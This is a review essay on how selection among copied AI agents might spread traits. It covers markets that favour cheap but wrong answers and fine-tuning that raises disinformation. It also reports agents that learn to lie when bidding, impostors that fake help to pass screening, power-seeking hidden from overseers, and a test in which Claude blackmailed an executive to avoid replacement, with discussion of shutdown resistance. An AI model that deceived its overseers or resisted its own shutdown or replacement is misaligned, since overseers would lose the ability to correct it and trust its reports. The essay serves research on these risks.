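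AI may harm people on balance even if some of its activity remains aligned. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds human population growth, that self-directed activity slows it, and that both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. If an aligned instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, AI is harmful on balance whenever less than a third of its activity is aligned. At 80% accuracy in the example, selection keeps only 18% of activity aligned, which is below that threshold.

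In this model, an AI population that can't recover by itself can't drive people to extinction, because as people become fewer they restore fewer instances, and each shock cuts the AI population further. An AI population that can recover by itself has no such limit. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the shocks. In 52% of the runs, alignment became high enough within ten human generations for people to keep growing in number. In one run they show in detail, five early shocks held AI back long enough for that to happen. In another, with only one early shock, AI grew faster and people declined.

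Strict control can backfire too. Suppose people penalize instances they judge to be self-directed by cutting the number of copies those instances can make, and misjudge one instance in ten. Helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, faking help well enough to pass every time reduces it by 15%, and copying through channels that people don't control reduces it by 20%. Genuine help then wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Selfish instances outgrow honest ones if the penalty is weaker than that. If it is stronger, it slows the misjudged honest instances so much that the fakes win, as the skillful impostors did in the example based on Christiano's essay.

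### What the result depends on

The argument for a mixture of aligned and self-directed instances assumes that instances of one lineage act independently. That is doubtful for copies of the same model, which will often respond alike to the same situation. Lo and Zhao also solve the case in which the whole lineage acts as one. Selection then favors either full alignment or none. In the example with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once the lineage's own capacity to recover exceeds about 16% of what people provide, compared with 53% when instances act independently.

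A more important assumption is that people help AI only after failures. If they also reward it in normal cycles with a fraction B of its usual earnings, using the same targeting, selection favors full alignment whenever

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

This has the same form as the rule for kin selection, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% offsets a disadvantage of 10%. Customers routinely pay for good service, so the more pessimistic results may not describe today's market. But accuracy here means accuracy about what benefits people. If users reward flattery as readily as good advice, accuracy falls toward one half and the reward has little effect.

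Nobody knows realistic values for these quantities, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. With no ability to recover independently and no normal rewards, only 2.4% of the combinations gave enough alignment to benefit people on balance as AI became very abundant. With a normal reward of 20%, the figure rose to 36.4%. These percentages are shares of invented cases, not probabilities, and there is no record of past shocks from which to estimate p.

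### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown values by creating their own market. Each run began with 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers each round. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

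In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the token market, there were no fines, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) they wrote. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a variant of a parent chosen at random from the five most profitable survivors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 created the variant by rewriting the parent's prompt, with instructions only to vary it. A third condition had no money, and in each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen parents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

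Under these rules, an agent in the accuracy market had to answer 80% of problems correctly to break even. The first agents answered 37% correctly, so they lost an average of 215 units a round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. The first agents in the token market lost a similar amount because they wrote about 309 tokens per answer.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
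|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

All four changes in the two markets were statistically significant, but neither change under random removal was. The agents inherited prompts written in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. One in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", and another included the phrase "Silence is mandatory".

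By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was earning about 70 units a round. The average agent in the token market was still losing about 60, so token use would probably have fallen further if the experiment had continued.

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points under random removal, where there was no selection. With only ten runs, this might be chance, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 might also tend to write more careful prompts whenever it rewrites one. Such a tendency belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation and could explain part of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared each market's last round with the last round under random removal. They could attribute the accuracy market's higher accuracy and the token market's lower accuracy and token use to selection. They could not do the same for the rise in token use in the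 accuracy market. The collapse in accuracy in the token market is the most convincing result, because rewriting, if anything, pushed accuracy up.

The family trees are also evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. That didn't happen in any run with random removal, although at least as many agents were replaced in those runs.

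### A trait that nobody paid for

Accuracy fell even though the token market did not penalize correct answers. Agents that wrote less survived longer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets more of these problems right when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. Accuracy was therefore a correlated trait, one that changes when selection acts on another trait with which it shares a cause. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong when agents were removed at random, so it comes from the model and not from the market.

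The populations changed as if someone were trying to save money at the customers' expense, but no agent could have planned this. The agents didn't know how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback on their answers and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to the selfish behavior that Hendrycks described, though no agent was pursuing its own interest.

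This makes Boudry's comparison with dogs less reassuring. The experimenters controlled every step of reproduction, so the agents were fully domesticated by his definition, but selection by a rule about cost still produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. A breeder who looked at the answers would have noticed. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that poor agents are less likely to succeed where customers check the work, but point out that in some fields customers can't or don't. The danger is greatest when the trait being selected has a price and is easy to measure, while the trait correlated with it is hard to see.

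The experiment was deliberately simple. It used one model and one kind of task, and the agents never traded or communicated. A pilot helped set the population size, the number of rounds and the instruction for rewriting prompts. The experimenters imposed the copying, so the results can't show whether AI agents would start to reproduce in a real economy, or how fast.

The agents also couldn't seek resources. They could only submit answers, and couldn't spend their balances, steal from one another or pay for copies, so the experiment doesn't test whether selection makes agents acquisitive. It does show that selection can change the behavior of AI agents within 25 rounds, and that a market can make a harmful trait more common by accident.

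### When the agents also learn

In three other studies, agents or models also learned from experience or advice, so it is harder to tell how much of the change came from selection between agents.

The earliest of these studies, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), had 12 agents play a game in which a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but a donor could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, and how that partner had behaved before. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies as advice, wrote their own strategies and joined the survivors in the next game. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three language models.

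Cooperation increased only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only in three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With GPT-4o, average wealth declined slightly in all five runs. Vallinder and Hughes also let agents spend resources to reduce another agent's wealth. Claude agents rarely used this option and did better with it available, while agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash used it in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer. All three models are long out of date, so the variety of outcomes now matters more than the models' ranking.

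In this game, survival depended directly on wealth, but generosity still spread in some populations. In six generations of the best Claude run, the agents that survived had been more generous than those that didn't. Competition for resources therefore doesn't always favor selfishness, at least when agents can see and respond to one another's records. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who had advised them, so part of the increase in generosity may have come from how Claude rewrites a strategy. The experiment had no condition with random survival to measure this, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues added one. The agents also knew that they were supposed to maximize their resources and that the best half would survive, so they could plan for both.

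In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition within training. They used two small models with published weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

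Training for approval increased harmful content in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. For example, the share of Qwen's pitches with false or misleading product claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4% with the first method. Disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with the second. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch whose description didn't mention silicone. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the second method.

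El and Zou interpret this as models competing better by becoming less honest, but models sometimes became less honest without competing much better. With the first method, Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by more than half, while its pitches won barely more often than before. The abstract hides such cases by pairing gains from one model or training method with harms from another. For instance, it lists Llama's 4.9% gain in votes alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Llama's sales pitches did become more persuasive, and human participants chose them over the untrained model's 56% of the time.

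In this study, selection is among messages written by a single model. Models do not compete to be copied, although they would if a company kept whichever one sold the most. The study is therefore closest to Christiano's account of selection during training.

In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), two agents bid for a contract. Each had private information about its own abilities, and a client chose between them based only on what they said. GPT-4o played the client and also counted the lies, for which it was given the private information. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The study covered six models and 50 contracts.

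When the instructions didn't mention deception, the rewrite raised win rates from 2–10% to 20–48%, depending on the model. Agents also spread their lies over more of the conversation. For GPT-5, the share of turns containing a deception rose from 64% to 78%. The models had already told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions before the rewrite, so reflection made an existing behavior more effective.

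Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can do better. Their experiment can't show this, because each agent rewrote its instructions only once and no agent was replaced by copies of a more successful one. In terms of the Price equation, all of the change came from transmission and none from selection. Their evidence on honesty is also hard to interpret, because Gemini won every contract after being instructed to pursue honest strategies, but the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session.

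Learning of this kind could make selection more dangerous. If one agent discovers a profitable lie and writes it into its instructions, the lie will spread to other agents when those instructions are copied. Neither Ying and colleagues nor El and Zou tested this kind of learning together with selection.

### Experiments on expansion and resources

No published experiment appears to have tested whether acquisitive AI agents take over when agents inherit different levels of acquisitiveness and compete to reproduce. Such a test could build on the arithmetic market by letting agents choose whether to spend money on better answers, on seizing more money or on making copies of themselves. A control condition with random survival would show what changes without selection.

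Several simulations include some of the conditions for selection among AI agents. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated landscape where agents gathered energy and reproduced. The population grew exponentially over 200 steps while food was plentiful. But all the agents started from identical conditions, so the study shows how existing models behave when they can reproduce, not how selection would change them.

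*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports hoarding and strategic reproduction in a survival simulation, and attributes both to what the model had learned from its training text. Attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions under moderate survival pressure. Agents running the same model made no attacks under rules that guaranteed their survival but made them compete for mates.

Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) have limited lifespans, compete for energy and leave written records that later agents can use. The paper's main findings are about cooperation, division of labor and the growth of a shared culture. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) is closer to the missing experiment in one respect, because its agents belong to different moral types and must use up health to reproduce. But its standard simulation starts with only eight agents and lasts at most 80 steps, so luck could easily decide which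 type does best.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) is the closest work on expansion itself. Hintze built language models that reproduce. The first had about 1.2 million parameters, tiny by current standards. When prompted, it wrote a short program that trained a new model to write the same program. Of every 20 offspring, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and errors in the rest stopped them from reproducing. In a version with extra text that the computer ignored, one model's harmless error passed to all 20 of its offspring, and then to all 20 offspring of one of those. The system therefore had variation and inheritance, and when Hintze added selection, the models became better at replicating.

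These models compete only at copying themselves. They cannot take over computers or acquire money, because a sandbox supplies everything they need and blocks network access. Five of nine leading models, when asked to write a program of this kind, produced one that worked for at least two generations. Hintze concludes that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large language model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

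A large model with access to its own files could copy them with little effort, but exact copies don't evolve. Hintze found that selection also pushes mutation rates down, and that a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its own rate to zero. A lineage that did this would keep expanding with whatever dispositions it had at that point.

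## How each selection argument compares with the power-seeking theorems

Anyone forecasting the future of such a lineage has to explain where its first dispositions came from. The power-seeking theorems concern that starting point, because they describe which behavior suits most of the goals an agent might have before it is copied.

The theorems and the selection arguments are both used to answer the same objection. In 2019 Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that AI won't be a product of natural selection, so we have no reason to expect it to want dominance as people do. Turner and colleagues reply that power-seeking can follow from the structure of an agent's environment, even if the agent has nothing like human instincts. Hendrycks develops the other reply, that AI will evolve by natural selection after all. Boudry and Friederich distinguish these two replies at the start of their paper,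 then discuss only the second.

Turner and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop the same feature, such as flight. Hendrycks also uses the idea, and lists self-preservation and power-seeking among the traits on which AIs might converge. But birds and bats both fly because flying helped their ancestors leave more offspring, and the theorem doesn't involve reproduction. Turner and colleagues also mention economists' work on which paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. This is a closer comparison because that work, like the theorem, concerns what a planner should choose.

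None of these authors goes through the arguments work by work. The entries below are inferences from the works, not their authors' own verdicts.

| Argument | What varies | What makes the copies | Must agents be good optimizers? | What the work proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking theorem, 2021 | One agent's reward function | Nothing | Yes, though a 2022 extension drops this | Given certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal at least as often as closing them |
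| Uploads, 1994 | Willingness to be copied and to work for little | Uploads, with lenders' money | Only well enough to earn a living | Nothing |
| Space colonists, 1998 | Preferences and travel strategies | Colonies that launch seeds | Yes, except at the very front | Several results about the front, given the model |
| Future evolution, 2004 | Whether minds keep consciousness and play | Uploads | No | Nothing |
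| Influence-seekers, 2019 | Policies that training tries out | Training, then developers | Well enough to see that good scores bring influence | Nothing |
| Production web, 2021 | How companies manage themselves | Companies that buy the same software | Only at production | Nothing |
| AI industry, 2023 | Traits of AI agents | Developers and customers, later AIs | No | Nothing about how strong selection is or what it favors |
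| Insurance model, 2026 | Share of activity that helps people | AI lineages, with people's help after failures | No | Which share selection favors, given the model |

### Where a trait starts and how fast it spreads

Suppose acquisitive agents make up 1% of a population and multiply by 1.03 each generation, while the others multiply by 1.02. After n generations, the ratio of acquisitive agents to others is

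(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^n

If one agent in a hundred is acquisitive at first, acquisitive agents make up half the population after about 471 generations. If only one in a million is, it takes about 1,416. Making the trait ten thousand times rarer only triples the time, so a selection argument doesn't depend on power-seeking being common at the start.

The theorem concerns the first factor, and selection affects the second. The theorem can't supply a figure for the first factor because it is based on a count of rearrangements of rewards, and as Thorstad objects, such a count is little help in predicting how any given agent will behave. But if trained agents' rewards were distributed like those rearrangements, most of the agents might seek power before selection began.

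Even then, acquisitive agents wouldn't necessarily stay in the majority. If screening removes 1% of acquisitive copies each generation, their growth factor falls to 1.0197 and their share declines, but it takes about 2,370 generations to fall from 1% to 0.5%, and their number still grows by almost 2% a generation. Screening that removes only 0.9% delays their majority to about generation 6,400 but doesn't prevent it. If screening removes 5%, they shrink from three quarters of the population to 1% in about 137 generations.

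Over short periods the starting share matters most. Without screening, ten generations raise the acquisitive share only from 1% to 1.1%. The starting share also matters more if developers train each generation from scratch, because training then resets the share each time and the effects of selection barely accumulate. In many cases, both selection and training will affect the share. Suppose screening removes 5% of acquisitive copies, but retraining makes one in every thousand copies of the other agents acquisitive. The acquisitive share then settles at about 2.5%, and the goals that training tends to produce matter in every generation.

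### Hanson's colonists and Bostrom's uploads

Hanson credits the idea behind his 1998 model to Carl Feynman, who suggested that selection might eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier. Earlier models of alien expansion borrowed from population biology and assumed a crude link between crowding and emigration. In Hanson's model, colonists choose when to leave, how fast to fly and where to land.

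Hanson's proof uses selection in one step, to rule out any front where lineages are still growing in number, since some of them could pull ahead. This determines which strategies can last at the front. To work out behavior elsewhere in the wave, Hanson assumes that all colonies share the same preferences and technology, that they care only about averages, and that each does the best it can given what it expects the others to do.

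The theorem keeps the environment fixed and covers most goals. Hanson's result covers only the goals that last at the front of colonization. It holds however many other goals colonists might have had, as long as some colonists start with the winning goals or acquire them later. It doesn't apply to the first colonists to leave home, because selection hasn't yet acted on their values.

Colonists at the front also don't need to be clever. Conditions there are always the same, so a colonist that follows a fixed rule, such as growing for 200 years and then flying 60 light-years, does as well as one that calculates. Farther back, colonists have to adjust to how crowded their region is and how far behind they have fallen, so Hanson's results for those colonists do depend on good decisions.

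Bostrom's 2004 paper compares two kinds of mind in one environment. The kind that spends resources on play loses if play leaves it with fewer copies, however rare or common a love of play is among possible goals. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, the argument therefore doesn't depend on a claim about most goals.

Instrumental convergence counts against Bostrom's conclusion. Selection can favor one goal over another only if the two lead to different behavior. If convergence were complete, music lovers and workaholics would gather resources equally fast, and competition would leave the mix of values unchanged. Shulman's Eudaimonians, who race first and enjoy themselves later, come close to this. Bostrom's scenario applies best to minds that are unwilling to put off all their enjoyment. So strong convergence, though a reason to fear that AIs will compete with people for resources, is also a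 reason to doubt that competition among AIs will eliminate any particular value.

### Christiano's count of goals

Christiano uses both selection and counting arguments in *What failure looks like*, published some months before the first version of the theorem. He expects influence-seekers to arise based on a count of the policies that a search might find, whereas Turner and colleagues count ways of rearranging rewards. Their proof about rewards doesn't settle his claim about policies, because training may reach some policies far more easily than others.

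He uses a selection argument to explain why he expects influence-seekers to spread. Once influence-seeking patterns exist, they tend to gain influence and can come to dominate a large system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". He treats competition as a safeguard, as when rival officials keep a corrupt colleague in check, whereas Hendrycks thinks it mainly rewards the greedy.

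Equal scores in training keep the second factor at 1, so the count matters more in Christiano's argument than the starting share of 1% did in the example. Christiano adds that the concern doesn't depend on how training works, because engineers who improved an automated company by trial and error could produce the same patterns.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) combines the two steps similarly. It cites the theorem and its extensions to some non-optimal agents, then adds that power-seeking often leads to results that developers reward. It also cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximize the reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. Punishing the power-seeking that people notice might not help, because it could reward an AI for seeking power discreetly. If screening in the example above removed 5% of openly acquisitive copies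 but none of the discreet ones, the discreet copies would still multiply by 1.03 and take over.

### What Hendrycks takes from the power-seeking literature

Hendrycks supports his claim that power-seeking can raise fitness with Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, not with the theorems. He cites the report again when he contrasts AI with a nuclear meltdown, whose radiation isn't trying to spread. For self-preservation, he cites Omohundro and a 1972 work by A. Harry Klopf on brain function and adaptive systems.

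Hendrycks gives his own reason why power would raise an agent's fitness. An agent with more influence and resources is better at achieving its creator's goals, so people adopt it more widely, and it may also pressure its user to keep it. In the theorem, by contrast, an agent keeps its options open because that serves its own goals. Hendrycks's argument requires that power make people want to copy the agent or leave them unable to stop. An agent that hoarded computing time for its own later use might fit the theorem but not Hendrycks's argument, because customers would find it too expensive.

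Hendrycks makes the most explicit comparison of the two approaches, in a table in his appendix. One column describes what he calls the "Unreliable Training Causes Misalignment" view, and the other his own. The table contrasts "instrumental convergence" with "fitness convergence", and an agent that seeks power with agents that use more energy or spread their information through more of space and time. He criticizes earlier work for relying on fragile mechanisms, such as a training flaw that makes an AI value the means to a goal as the goal itself.

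That criticism doesn't apply to the theorem, because an agent that learned exactly the reward its developers wrote down could still have a reason to avoid shutdown. The theorem's weak point is the one Thorstad identified.

Selection arguments and the power-seeking theorems can also make opposite predictions. Hendrycks points out that selection sometimes reduces power, as when elephants evolve to be much smaller where there are no predators. Shulman's emulations show the conflict more clearly, because a copy that accepts deletion gives up all its options, yet the willingness to be deleted can spread. The predictions agree again if the copy's goal is the success of its lineage, since deletion then does little to set back that goal and a lot to advance it.

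Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive when an agent has a chance at near-absolute power. Selection arguments are strongest where many agents compete over many generations and none has such a chance. Evidence against one approach may therefore not weaken the other.

### Does a survival drive need selection?

Boudry has compared the two approaches most directly, and he thinks only selection would produce a robust drive to survive. In Quillette he calls selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures, and says instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. The contrast is a little unfair, because selection's long record is in animals and neither approach has a comparable record in AI.

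Boudry gives his reasons in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress. Animals have goals that persist from one situation to the next, because staying alive nearly always helped their ancestors reproduce. A chess program's goal covers one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. Boudry sees no reason why more intelligent systems should have more persistent goals unless people breed them blindly. He thinks developers should write goals that apply only while the system is running and that always give way to new instructions.

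Under the theorem, a chess program also has no reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown isn't among the outcomes the program considers. An agent working on a long project, however, may know that its operators can stop it. Boudry is right that developers don't have to give such an agent unlimited goals, but they may want it to overcome obstacles for weeks at a time. It would then have to treat shutdown differently from every other obstacle.

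Human Progress also includes his suggestion of an explicit rule that sets the agent's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. This may be too weak. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 each day and its operators decide to stop it on day 50. It receives nothing more if it complies, and nothing more if it resists and its reward drops to zero from then on, so it has no reason to prefer complying. Developers would have to reward it for complying or take away reward it had already received. Even this would work only if training had made the agent pursue that reward and developers could detect the resistance.

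Boudry also discusses a test in which Anthropic's Claude played an email agent at a fictional company and threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. He thinks the model was continuing a story, using patterns from human writing, and that almost every detail in the prompt pointed toward blackmail. If so, the threat is poor evidence that the model had a survival goal of its own. But natural selection shaped the people whose writing it learned from, so an AI might pick up self-preserving behavior from them without evolving it or arriving at it by reasoning. Boudry accepts that such imitation is a good reason not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. If the behavior also helped some agents stay in use longer, selection could spread it, whatever its origin.
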